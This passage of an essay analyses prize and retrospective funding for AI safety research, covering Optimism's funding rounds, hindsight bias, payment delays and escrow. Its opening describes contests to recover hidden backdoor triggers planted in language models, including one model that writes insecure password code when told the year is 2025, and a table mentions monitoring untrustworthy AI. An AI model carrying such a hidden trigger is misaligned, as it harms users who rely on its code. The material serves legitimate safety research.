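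Checking was not always straightforward, even with a known answer. The practice model was supposed to respond to the first 15 digits of pi, but mentioning pi often triggered it too. tushard found that telling the first large model that the current year was 2025 made it write a login program that handled passwords insecurely. This happened repeatedly, but the prompt was not the trigger the organisers had planted. A contest with one correct answer does not reward such a discovery, even if it is useful, but a retrospective funder could still pay for it.

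A similar contest in July 2026 addressed a different concern, that organisers might change the answer after seeing the entries. In *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, entrants had to find a trigger sentence in one of seven models. The organisers published a *cryptographic commitment*, a coded record that hides the answer but lets everyone check later that it has not changed. Entrants could also test an answer by typing it in, since the right sentence would set off the hidden behaviour.

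Grant programmes for alignment research are now far larger than any of these contests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first awards by the Alignment Project, an international fund that the institute leads. More than 800 teams applied, the organisers asked 101 of them for full proposals, and 60 received grants in 2026. The fund has £27 million in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Most of the unsuccessful teams lost only the time they had spent on a short application, whereas someone who entered the Alignment Prize and won nothing had already done the research. It is too early to tell whether the grants will produce more good work for the money than the contests did.

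### The 2026 proposals for much larger prizes

Donors may soon have far more to give. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would total about $38 billion by one estimate. Existing grantmakers could struggle to spend even a small part of this money well. At Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, three people evaluated more than $140 million of technical AI safety grants in 2025.

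Several people have therefore proposed pull funding, arguing that a funder who pays for results does not have to choose among thousands of applicants. Their suggestions include an AI safety prize of at least $100 million, and bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for smaller results, such as reproducing a paper's central finding. Donors could also make an advance market commitment for tools to audit AI systems. One plan is to start by spending a few million dollars on deciding which results to buy. Experts would estimate what each was worth, perhaps by dividing imaginary money among the results, and lawyers and economists would write the terms. Investors could then fund competing teams in return for a share of any winnings.

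Large prizes would save time on choosing applicants, but running them takes time and money. The Royal Agricultural Society was spending about £2,000 a year on its trials by 1878, and cost was a major reason why it later held fewer of them. The AI Alignment Prize paid only $60,000, but a lack of time to run it still limited it. A contest scored by a computer avoids much of this work, but only if experts have found a target that entrants can't meet with useless work.

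Delaney therefore sorts AI safety problems by how easily someone could check a solution:

| Problem | What a prize could reward | How well it suits a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying how people use AI chips | A device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them | Best, because experts can specify it in detail |
| Controlling untrustworthy AI | A weaker model that catches a stronger one's harmful actions, within a limit on computing | Fairly well, if there is a good benchmark |
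| Understanding how models work | Finding a hidden trigger | Well for some problems, but the field's methods change quickly |
| Alignment | An expert panel's agreement that someone has solved it, or the best paper of the year | Poorly, because nobody can specify a solution |
| AI policy | A good policy project | Poorly, because judgements are too subjective |

The ranking makes sense, but the top-ranked problems may not be the most important. Donors who put most of their money into prizes would be choosing problems partly because the answers are easy to score. Delaney accepts that a panel could offer perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, but doubts that one prize at the end is the best way to pay for many small advances. A panel may also struggle to judge such work.

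Another objection is that a laboratory may not need a prize to attract people to the most checkable problems, because it can set AI systems to work on improving a reliable score. Supporters reply that AI systems do best when the score rises with each small improvement, so a prize could instead target results that are easy to recognise but give no sign of progress along the way. The hidden triggers were partly like this, since a nearly correct guess might produce nothing.

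A very large prize may also attract little more work than a smaller one. In 2022 Rethink Priorities roughly estimated how much work an alignment prize of up to $1 billion would attract. It guessed that the Millennium Prizes, seven awards of $1 million for famous mathematical problems, had attracted 7 million hours of work since 2000, and that a reasonably well-run alignment prize might attract a fortieth as much. That would be 175,000 hours, or about 6% of all the time people had spent on AI safety by then. If somebody won the $1 billion, the funder would have paid about $5,700 an hour, compared with about $570 if a $100 million prize had attracted the same work.

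These figures came from about 16 hours of research and are mostly guesswork. They also apply only if somebody wins. With a 10% chance of a winner, the $1 billion prize would cost $100 million on average. But Rethink Priorities thought that a $100 million prize might attract nearly as many entries, and that the support of respected researchers could matter more than the extra money. It also warned that a badly chosen question could draw talented people into making AI more powerful.

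Another reason for donors to pay later, according to Delaney, is that their investments may grow in the meantime. If returns are very high, waiting could more than double what they can give. A reader pointed out that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the people doing the research. If everyone can double their money in a year, a donor can promise $200,000 next year instead of granting $100,000 now, at no extra cost. But a researcher who needs $100,000 today has to get it from an investor, who will also want $200,000 back next year. Even if success is certain, the larger payment buys no more research than the grant would have. The donor gains only if their investments grow faster than those of the researcher's backers, as they may for someone who owns shares in a fast-growing AI company that outsiders cannot yet buy.

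## Can the value of research be judged afterwards?

A donor who pays later still has to decide what the finished work is worth. Buterin claims that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. This claim has had one large test, Optimism's retrospective funding rounds. Optimism runs a network that handles transactions more cheaply than the Ethereum blockchain it is built on, and it earns fees from them. It pays for public goods, such as free software that any developer can use, because they bring more activity to the network but earn their makers little.

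### From 22 voters to a formula

The 22 voters in the first round, in 2021, divided their $1 million fairly evenly. Buterin noticed at the time that the best-paid project received only three times as much as the one in 25th place. The voters also lacked the knowledge to judge some of the work. One site, ethereum.cn, translated technical articles into Chinese. To judge it, a voter had to read Chinese, know the Chinese Ethereum community and be able to tell whether beginners found the site helpful. Practically none of the voters could do all of this. Adding five voters from China would have helped, but the other 22 would still have been voting on a site they could not assess.

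Buterin thought the winners were somewhat better than those of Gitcoin, a programme in which a crowd of donors had supported many promising new projects. Finished work may be easier to judge, or a few skilled voters may choose better than a crowd. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two programmes differed in both who judged the projects and when.

The number of projects then grew much faster than the number of voters. The second round paid 195 recipients in 2023. For the third, later that year, Optimism offered 30 million OP, its own currency, worth about $53 million according to Blockworks' *Optimism squabbles over public goods funding to VC-backed projects*. It received 1,594 applications. Cuesta Cañada (2024), in *RetroPGF 3*, reports that the organisers rejected 967 for spam and broken rules, but 145 voters still had 643 projects to consider.

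The median voter spent 16 hours on the round, or about a minute and a half per project. Voters chose which projects to judge, and some picked those they already knew and liked. A project needed votes from at least 17 people to receive anything, so applicants lobbied voters. In a small poll, voters reported receiving more than 15 private messages each. Applicants reported their own achievements in whatever terms they liked, so voters had few comparable figures.

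Optimism paid 501 of the projects. A recipient in the top 1% got about six times as much as the median recipient. The best-paid project, Protocol Guild, shared 660,000 OP among more than 100 full-time contributors, or about 6,000 OP each, while the 112 people who applied as individuals received an average of 15,000 OP. The 20% of projects that brought in the most fees received only 5% of the money.

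In the fourth round, in 2024, voters chose which measures should count, such as the fees a project had generated or the number of real people who seemed to use it, and no longer judged the projects themselves. A formula then used their choices to divide 10 million OP among the projects. Voting took two hours on average. According to Optimism's *Retro Funding 4*, 71% of the voters who answered a survey thought this method measured impact more accurately than reviewing projects one by one.

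The formula had weaknesses. Ten of the sixteen measures relied on a model to tell real users from automated accounts, and some voters thought the model too strict while others thought it too lax. Some measures used a logarithmic scale, on which a project with 10,000 transactions might score 4 and one with 1,000 might score 3. Optimism found that voters had not clearly understood the effect of choosing such a scale. Voters could also see how each measure affected particular projects, so they could build a ballot that favoured the ones they liked.

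In the fifth round, later in 2024, voters went back to judging projects, but each voter was assigned a single category of 20 to 30. Of the 111 voters, 56 counted as experts, either because Optimism had invited them from outside or because of their record of published code. In *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*, Cervone found that 80% of voters gave something to every project in their category, and the awards were the most even of the first five rounds.

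| Round | What voters did | Projects paid | How uneven the awards were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | Voted on projects | 58 | Top project got 3 times as much as the 25th |
| 3 (2023) | Named an amount for each project they chose to judge | 501 | Top 1% got about 6 times the median |
| 4 (2024) | Chose measures for a formula | More than 200 | Top projects got about 38 times the median |
| 5 (2024) | Rated every project in one category | 79 | Top project got 2.5 times the median |

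Nobody knows which of these distributions was closest to the projects' real value. But if values differ a lot, equal awards discourage the best work. Suppose a strong result is worth $300,000 and a weak one $50,000, and a jury that can't decide between them pays $175,000 for each. Researcher A, with a 50% chance of the strong result, expects $87,500 for $100,000 of work and doesn't take part. Someone certain to produce the weak result for $60,000 makes a $115,000 profit.

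### Experts, and the reward for splitting work

Experts were more willing than other voters to favour a few projects. If only the experts' votes had counted, go-ethereum, a widely used program for running Ethereum, would have received 146,000 OP more than the 235,000 it got. The experts largely agreed on which projects were best but not on how much those projects deserved. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concludes more generally that people are good at judging which of two things is more valuable but bad at judging by how much.

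A funder could therefore ask experts only to rank the projects, and pay according to a scale it had fixed in advance. The experts would not have to judge how much better one project was than another, which is the judgement they make worst. But the funder would have to guess how unequal the results would be, and would overpay everyone in a poor year.

After seeing both sets of awards, about 80% of the voters who answered a survey preferred the experts' version. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, since half of the voters were experts themselves, and voters may prefer awards that are wrong. Of everything Optimism paid for, research and development was the most like scientific research. The two groups differed least on this category, and its awards were the most even of the three. Cervone had expected a few breakthroughs to take most of the money there, and suspects that even the experts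 struggled to tell the projects apart.

The fifth round also gave teams a reason to split their work into smaller projects, because each award depended on the median vote. Suppose five voters would give a large project 2%, 3%, 4%, 12% and 20% of the money. The average is about 8%, but the median is 4%, so the team gets 4% however large the two highest votes are. If the team submits the same work as five small projects, and most voters give 1.5% to any project that did some good, it gets 7.5%.

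Several teams received more after splitting their work into separate applications. Nethermind received 248,000 OP in the third round and 438,000 for two applications in the fifth, while go-ethereum, with one application, fell from 496,000 to about 235,000. Splitting may not explain all of the difference, because some small projects that had not split also gained, and the two rounds had different budgets and rules. The second round used the mean instead of the median, according to *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025). A mean would count the two enthusiasts, but it would also let one voter raise a friend's award by naming a huge figure.

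Some disputes among voters were about who should be paid rather than about evidence. In the third round, they argued over whether to pay projects that already had venture capital. After the first round, Buterin had set out the case for favouring people who needed the money more. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of a retrospective payment and a 30% chance of succeeding some other way, such as being hired on good terms. If the two are independent, the developer has a 35% chance of ending up with neither. If voters give the payments only to people who have had no other success, that chance falls to 20%.

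This would reduce the risk that deters cautious researchers. But voters would have to look into applicants' finances, and successful teams would have a reason to look poor. Buterin favoured doing only a little of it. Even when voters know what a project achieved, they still have to decide whether to pay for achievement or for need.

### Whether the payments did any good

After five rounds, the evaluators admitted in *Lessons learned* that they had no data showing that retrospective funding improved outcomes. Cervone had found in *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?* that the number of developers on funded projects had risen since the third round, even compared with projects that had never received retrospective funding. But voters had picked the funded projects because they were doing well, so the projects might have grown anyway.

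A sixth round, in late 2024, changed the judges again. Citizens' House's *Retro Funding Round 6* reports that 60 guests and 78 regular voters submitted ballots. Optimism had chosen the guests at random, according to its *Citizens House*. Cervone's organisation, Open Source Observer, argued afterwards that no improvement to the voting would solve the problem and that Optimism had to learn to measure impact.

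Optimism took this advice in 2025 and had voters choose between whole scoring formulas, which the designers adjusted every month. Only Open Source Observer, the organisation that had diagnosed a lack of measurement, was eligible to propose formulas. One voter objected that this just moved power from the people who judged projects to whoever wrote the formula. Cervone replied that his group did not want to remain the only provider, and that its data and code were public.

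In *Part 2*, Cervone reports that the money users kept in applications on the network that had applied for funding rose by $800 million, or 21%, between January and June 2025. Without two of them, Uniswap and Morpho, the total fell by $235 million. Other programmes were also paying many of the same teams at the time. In interviews, growing teams said the payments helped them hire, while established teams said the money did not change their plans.

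Cervone proposed a much better test, which was to fund a random half of the projects that only just qualified and compare them with the other half. Optimism stopped before holding another round in which to try it. A draft budget in July 2025 would have allowed up to 20 million OP for the next season, but Optimism's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* (2025) cut this to 5 million. Voters also lost their say over the formulas, because Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* had concluded that choosing one was difficult without technical expertise.

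No new round began, and in January 2026 Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced a pause of at least 12 months so that the organisation could focus on business customers. By August, Optimism had committed 81.4 million of the 859 million OP it had set aside, less than a tenth, and its *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) forecast no further payments before May 2027.

The pause was a business decision and doesn't prove that people can't judge past work. But nearly four years of rounds had not produced the kind of evidence that might have protected the budget. Two months after the announcement, Owocki (2026) was much more optimistic in *Retroactive Funding*, pointing out that Filecoin, Celo and other networks had copied the idea. Their adoption of it shows that organisations can run such rounds, but not that they pay for the right things. In one Filecoin round, 92%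 of the money went to applicants who had taken part before, which may have been because they were the best or because voters recognised their names.

### How well scientists judge published papers

Optimism's voters were often busy people looking at work outside their field. Scientists reading papers in their own field should do better, but they also disagree a great deal. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013), in *The Assessment of Science*, studied thousands of biomedical papers that experts had scored after publication. Two experts' scores for the same paper had a correlation of less than 0.4. At 0.4, two experts would agree on whether a paper belonged in the better half about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

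A panel is more consistent than one expert. If individual experts' scores correlate at 0.4, the average scores of two separate panels of five correlate at about 0.77. But a panel can't correct an error that all its members share. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki found that experts overrated papers in prestigious journals, and that their scores agreed even less after controlling for the journal. Citation counts didn't solve the problem, because they also depend heavily on luck.

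Hindsight leaves much more doubt about a paper's value than Buterin's phrase suggests, at least in the first few years. This doesn't mean that judging papers afterwards is worse than forecasting, since reviewers of proposals disagree too.

Even a few decades can be too short to judge a paper's value. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for ones that other scientists had ignored for a long time and then suddenly begun to cite. One example is a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, which described a way of summarising many measurements with a few numbers. Citations to it took off around a century later, after computers had made large data sets common. A jury in 1911 could have checked Pearson's algebra, but to judge the paper's value it would have had to predict this change.

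### What judges remember about the odds

Some retrospective funding schemes also require judges to work out how a project looked before it began. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, showed how hard this is. People read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of several outcomes. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at about 57%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still affected their estimates. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*.

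A bias of that size would badly distort prices for the 2024 impact certificates. Under their pricing rule, a $20,000 conference with a 50% chance of going well should earn $40,000 if it does. If the judge, knowing that it went well, remembers the chance as 73%, the judge pays only about $27,400. An investor who correctly estimated 50% then gets back an average of $13,700 on the $20,000 investment. Because hindsight bias makes successful long shots look safer than they were, the investors who took the most risk lose the most.

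It also weakens the main defence against harmful gambles. Take a project with an even chance of doing $1 million of good or $2 million of harm. On average it does $500,000 of harm, so a careful funder should refuse to reward it even after a success. But a judge who remembers the chance of success as 73% will calculate an expected benefit of $190,000, and pay. The more extreme gamble described earlier, with a 30% chance of going well, would still fail the test.

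The obvious remedy is to write down the odds before the work starts. A funder that did this for every project would be reviewing proposals again, which retrospective funding was supposed to avoid. It could instead do this only in fields where failure might hurt other people.

### Written criteria and expert juries

A funder can avoid some of these problems by publishing a precise test in advance, but people may then meet the test without doing anything useful. In Optimism's fourth round, projects received extra money if their code was open source, which they could establish with a suitable licence and a public copy of the code. An audit found problems with 20 of the 94 projects that qualified. Thirteen had files with conflicting licences, five gave no way to check that the public code was the code they ran, and two had not published all of their code. Many of these may have been honest mistakes,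 but a project that cheated would have received the same extra money.

Gaming also defeats screening. Researcher B did not compete for the $250,000 prize because B's project had a 10% chance of success. If B could spend the same $100,000 on a useless trick that had a 50% chance of passing the written test, B would have as much reason to enter as A, and the funder would pay for something worthless if B won.

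In 2025 Optimism tried to prevent this by publishing the data and the measures but not the weight of each measure. It promised in its *Retro Funding Season 7 Governance Process* to reveal the weights at the end of the season. Hiding the weights makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for honest teams to plan, since they no longer know what will count, as they did in the fourth round.

Expert juries can recognise a useless trick, but entrants can't be sure what else a jury will reject. This uncertainty deters researchers in the same way as a lower chance of success. Researcher A, with an even chance of success, expects to receive $125,000 on average from a $250,000 prize. If A expects the jury to reject one sound result in four, this falls to $93,750 and A no longer enters. At that prize, A enters only if the jury seems likely to accept at least four sound results in five.

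The dispute over XPRIZE's Feed the Next Billion involved both problems. The contest offered $15 million for chicken breast or fish fillet substitutes. By one critic's account, XPRIZE introduced new rules partway through, and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams met the measurable standards XPRIZE had given them but failed the judges' subjective assessment. XPRIZE awarded no grand prize, and the contestants were furious.

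Even if that account is right, the judges' objection may have been reasonable, since a fillet can meet every target for weight and protein and still be something few people would want to eat again. But the teams had planned their spending around the published standards, and they bore the cost when meeting those standards was not enough. XPRIZE could have told them from the start how much the judges' opinion would count, or had the judges taste early versions while the teams could still change the recipe or quit before spending much.

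Juries that meet repeatedly have another advantage, because entrants can study their past decisions, but this helps only if the rules stay the same. Optimism changed its method in almost every round, so developers could learn little from one round about what the next would reward.

### Work that a judge can assess quickly

Whether a result is sound is usually easier to settle than what it is worth:

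| Finished work | What a judge can check within months | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether it is correct, especially if a computer can check each step | What other people will do with it |
| Working device | Whether it passes a test under realistic conditions | Whether anybody will buy or use it |
| Benchmark result | Whether the system gets the same score on questions it has not seen | Whether the score reflects a useful ability |
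| Software or data that others use | How many people use it | What they would have used instead |
| New concept or research programme | Whether experts find it clear and interesting | Nearly everything that matters |

A funder can pay for the first three soon after completion if it has already decided what success is worth. The Vesuvius Challenge and DARPA's desert race met this condition. Otherwise, the funder can check the result and still not know how much to pay. In the 2023 trial of impact certificates, for example, one judge valued a project at fifty times the median figure.

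For most of the work that can be checked quickly, however, the funder could have offered an ordinary inducement prize. Retrospective funding was especially attractive because it could reward ideas nobody had thought to ask for, but many of those belong in the last row of the table. It has a clear advantage over a prize only when nobody could have specified the work in advance and its usefulness shows soon afterwards. The winning entry in Google's 2002 contest, which limited searches to a geographic area, met both conditions, as does a free software library that thousands of developers adopt within a year. A new theory of how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals usually does not, and a jury that meets a year after publication will mostly be forecasting its usefulness.

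## Long delays and existential risk: paying for results that come late or cannot be seen

A jury should judge a new theory more accurately after 15 years than after one, because by then it can see who used the theory and what came of it. But the researcher has to manage without the money for those 15 years, and the funder may go bankrupt or lose interest before paying. Research on existential risk is even harder to reward this way, because the only visible result of success may be that a disaster did not happen, and a bad enough failure would leave no funders or researchers alive.

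### What a 15-year wait adds to the price

Researcher A has a project that costs $100,000 and a 50% chance of success. Leaving aside A's dislike of risk, a prize of $200,000 is enough if the funder pays at once. Suppose instead that the funder pays after 15 years, and that A, or whoever lends A the money, requires a return of 10% a year. The prize then has to be

$200,000 × 1.1¹⁵ ≈ $835,000.

If A also sees only a 70% chance that the funder will keep its promise, the prize has to be

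$835,000 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $1.19 million.

Fifteen years is a realistic delay. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of time lags in health research, includes an estimate of 10 to 17 years from the discovery of a drug to its sale.

The larger prize isn't necessarily more expensive for the funder, which can invest the money in the meantime. The table shows what an $835,000 prize costs in today's money, given that A fails half the time:

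| Yearly growth of the funder's money | Amount to set aside today | Average cost today |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $402,000 | $201,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 15% | $103,000 | $51,000 |

If the funder's money grows at 10%, the prize costs the funder the same on average as a $100,000 grant. If the money grows more slowly than the return A requires, the delay costs the funder extra. At 5%, the funder has to set aside more than the $300,000 that a success is worth, so it won't offer the prize.

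This is why a reader objected to Delaney's suggestion that donors to AI safety could gain by paying later. Delaney answered that philanthropists will generally earn better returns than researchers, because they have better investment opportunities, know more about investing and can tolerate more risk.

That is probably true of the returns each side can earn, but the size of the prize depends on the return the researcher requires. A scientist with savings in the bank might accept 5% a year. One who has to borrow to pay the rent might need 20%, which would require a prize of about $3.1 million. So the disadvantages Delaney attributes to researchers can make waiting more expensive.

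Investors could take on the wait by buying impact certificates, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes for theoretical ideas whose value nobody can judge at first. But professional investors can buy many of the same assets as the donor, so they will want a similar return for waiting.

Long waits also seem to affect which research gets done. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) describes evidence from the United States, where companies usually have to show that a cancer drug prolongs survival before they can sell it. A trial in patients with late-stage cancer can show this quickly, while one in patients with early-stage cancer may take ten years or more. Companies have developed far more drugs for late-stage cancer than for early-stage cancer.

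Biology might explain that difference, so Budish, Roin and Williams looked for cancers where early treatment doesn't require a longer trial in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*. For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators routinely accept blood cell counts as an early sign that a drug works. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly forms of these cancers, while for other cancers it improved mostly for the deadliest forms. Budish and colleagues estimate that the missing drugs would be worth tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States.

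This is good evidence that people who are paid for results avoid slow projects, though it probably overstates the effect of waiting alone. A patent usually starts soon after a company develops a drug, so a long trial also leaves less time to sell the drug at a high price. A prize that grew each year would not have that drawback.

### The Future Fund prize

A promise can also fail long before the results arrive. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead estimated a 15% chance that losing control of AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AI that could replace human workers was built by 2070. Anyone whose analysis moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000. Because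 entrants might doubt that the fund would admit such a large mistake, a separate panel of forecasters would look for deserving entries that the fund had passed over.

The fund never judged the entries. Its staff resigned seven weeks after the contest opened. According to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

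In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) described spending a couple of weeks researching an entry and planning to spend five more. Arel could still stop, but anyone who had finished an essay had already put in all the work.

That month another funder, Open Philanthropy (2022), announced its own contest for the following year and accepted work posted since 23 September, when the first contest had opened. Open Philanthropy (2023) described its prizes as "much smaller", with $225,000 for six winners. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions and first prizes of $50,000, a thirtieth of the Future Fund's maximum. The new contest gave entrants to the first contest some chance of payment, but they could not have counted on it when they started.

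The collapse also hurt grant recipients. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) reports that some university researchers never received promised money, while others tried to return their grants before a court could order them to. But grant recipients can at least stop work when the payments end.

The Future Fund was an extreme case, but a 70% chance of payment may not be too pessimistic for an ordinary foundation. A funder with a little over a 2% chance of failing each year has about a 30% chance of failing within 15 years.

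### Escrow, trusts and several payers

Delaney recommends that a prize come from a reputable organisation that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. A funder can also put the money in *escrow*, where an independent agent holds it until someone meets the agreed conditions. This protects researchers if the funder changes its mind or later goes bankrupt. It might not protect them if the money was stolen, as prosecutors alleged FTX's was.

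Escrow can be expensive over 15 years. Suppose the funder knows it will pay, but A believes the chance of payment is only 70%. Without escrow, the funder has to promise $1.19 million, which takes $286,000 today if its investments grow by 10% a year. With escrow, the funder has to promise only $835,000, but it must deposit $464,000 today if the agent keeps the money in safe bonds that pay 4%. Escrow is cheaper only if the account grows by more than about 7.4% a year, and investments with returns that high can also lose value.

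An *endowed trust* owns a fund of investments that its trustees must spend on a stated purpose. It can outlive the donor and invest for growth, but the trustees still have to interpret the promise. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* (2022) set aside $7 million for seven mathematical problems and give the institute sole authority to interpret or change the rules. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a solution only after it has been published, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

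The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude. By December the institute had not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The institute still had the $1 million after 26 years, and a computer had checked the proof, but nobody could be sure the institute would pay. A promise to pay in 2041 for useful AI safety research would leave much more to interpret.

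Having several independent funders can help, depending on what each promises. Suppose three funders each have a 70% chance of paying. If each promises a third of the prize, A has only a 2.7% chance of getting nothing, but still receives 70% of the money on average. If each instead guarantees the full amount should the others fail, A has a 97.3% chance of full payment, and a prize of about $859,000 is enough. This works only if the funders don't all fail together. Donors whose wealth is mostly in AI companies' shares could all lose it in the same crash.

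### When success looks like nothing happening

Suppose a judge in 2041 has the money and wants to reward whoever prevented an AI catastrophe. Before the outcome is known, the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain safety technique works. If it doesn't work, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and if it does, the chance is 5%. When no catastrophe happens, the judge's confidence in the technique should rise to

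(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51.4%.

Fifteen safe years have taught the judge almost nothing, because they were likely either way. The evidence is strong only if disaster was nearly certain without the technique:

| Chance of disaster if the technique doesn't work | Chance of disaster if it works | Judge's confidence after no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 0% | 53% |
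| 50% | 10% | 64% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |

When a danger is common, a judge can compare many cases. For example, an airline regulator can count crashes before and after a new rule. A judge can't do this for human extinction, because it has never happened.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, has tried to reward people who prevented disasters. Its first award, of $50,000, went to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 (Davey, 2017, *55 Years After Preventing Nuclear Attack, Arkhipov Honored*). The next went to the family of Stanislav Petrov, who had died the year before. In 1983, Petrov reported a warning of five American missiles as a false alarm. Tegmark (2018), in *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII*, says that his daughter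 first heard of this 15 years later.

These cases are unusually easy to judge because one person made one decision at a known moment. Even so, Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning. A research programme that made war slightly less likely would leave no such moment to judge. The Future of Life Institute's *Future of Life Award* lists later awards for eradicating smallpox and protecting the ozone layer. People could recognise these successes because they had been counting smallpox cases and measuring ozone. In 2024 the institute honoured three people for laying the foundations of AI ethics and safety, although nobody can yet know whether AI will turn out well.

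Even when a success is obvious, judges may disagree about who deserves the credit. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that one of its AI systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which also carries a Clay prize, people asked whether the system had drawn on the work of two mathematicians who were close to a similar result (*Smithsonian Magazine*, "A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize"). Credit for a safe decade with AI would be harder to assign, because there would be thousands of possible contributors.

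### Why the most worried researchers value the reward least

A researcher can collect a later reward only if humanity survives. If A thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction within the 15 years, the $835,000 prize has to rise to about $879,000, and at 50% it has to rise to $1.67 million. The people who think extinction is most likely therefore have to be promised the largest prizes, although many of them may want to do the work anyway.

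A funder that shares A's fears can afford this, because it won't have to pay after an extinction. A more optimistic funder expects to pay almost every time A succeeds, so it may prefer to recruit less worried researchers.

The reward also does little to penalise useless work. If the danger is only 10%, a researcher whose technique does nothing still has a 90% chance of reaching 2041 and telling the judges that it helped. This problem is separate from harmful gambles, since it arises even when the technique is harmless.

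### Paying for early signs

A funder could avoid much of the wait by paying for intermediate results, much as drug regulators accept a blood count in place of survival. Suppose A's project has a 50% chance of giving a promising result after two years, but only half of these results prove useful by year 15. A prize for the early result has to be $242,000, and a prize for proven usefulness about $1.67 million. If the funder's money grows by 5% a year, the early prize costs it about $110,000 on average in today's money, and the late one $201,000.

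But the early prize also attracts people who can produce promising results but don't expect them to be useful. Cancer drugs give some idea of how much this matters. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has approved some drugs on early signs, such as shrinking tumours, on condition that the company then tests whether patients benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 166 such approvals of cancer drugs up to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had become regular approvals, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still undecided.

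Of the 102 follow-up trials behind the regular approvals, 34 showed that patients lived longer. That count understates the value of the early signs, because drugs can help in other ways. Nearly half of the trials that could be rated on a European scale showed a large benefit. The programme also brought important drugs to patients about three years sooner.

Companies have less reason to finish a follow-up trial quickly once they can sell the drug. Regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already under way at early approval, and 5.6 years when it had not begun. A funder could therefore hold back part of the money. *end grant writing; award prizes for papers instead* (January 2026) proposes paying half of a prize on publication and, after an independent replication, a quarter each to the original researchers and the people who repeated the work. Some committees would look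 for papers up to five years old that earlier committees had missed. According to the proposal itself, this would still discourage long projects.

Early signs of success are harder to trust in work on existential risk than in medicine. Doctors can follow thousands of patients to check whether blood counts predict survival. AI researchers can check whether a safety test predicts how today's models behave, but not whether it predicts a catastrophe that has never happened. Paying for good results on such tests will raise scores, but it may or may not improve safety.

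### Ten juries, one year apart

A commenter under Delaney's post proposed a *Rolling Hindsight* prize for "making things go well" over ten years of work, starting in 2027. Ten juries would judge each year's work, one after a year, the next after two years, and so on up to ten. Each would award $10 million to whoever had done the most good in that year, or split it among several projects. Payments would start in the second year, peak at $100 million in the eleventh and end in the twentieth. With ten years of work and ten juries for each, the total is

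10 × 10 × $10 million = $1 billion.

This has advantages over one distant jury. If an early jury makes a mistake, the project loses only part of its reward, and researchers can learn from the first decisions what judges value while there is still time to respond. Compensating A for the wait also costs less. If every jury paid A the same amount for a success, each would need to pay about $32,500, or $325,000 in all, whereas a single payment after ten years would have to be about $519,000. Each jury's $10 million could cover about 300 successes at $32,500 each.

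But A can't assume that every jury will pay. The early juries would mostly be forecasting, and if only the last five recognised the work, each would have to pay about $85,000. If the juries gave most of the money to a few famous projects, nearly everyone else could ignore the prize. The commenter saw that the prize depends almost entirely on choosing the juries and getting them to describe in advance what they would count as making things go well. Without that, I doubt many researchers would change their plans. Ten juries also can't see a prevented disaster any better than one can, and they may repeat the same mistake if they read one another's decisions.

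### Leaving the judgement to later AI

Delaney would prefer to wait longer and let juries of superintelligent AI make the awards, once it is clear how things went and who contributed most. This would also save the time of human experts, which is scarce now.

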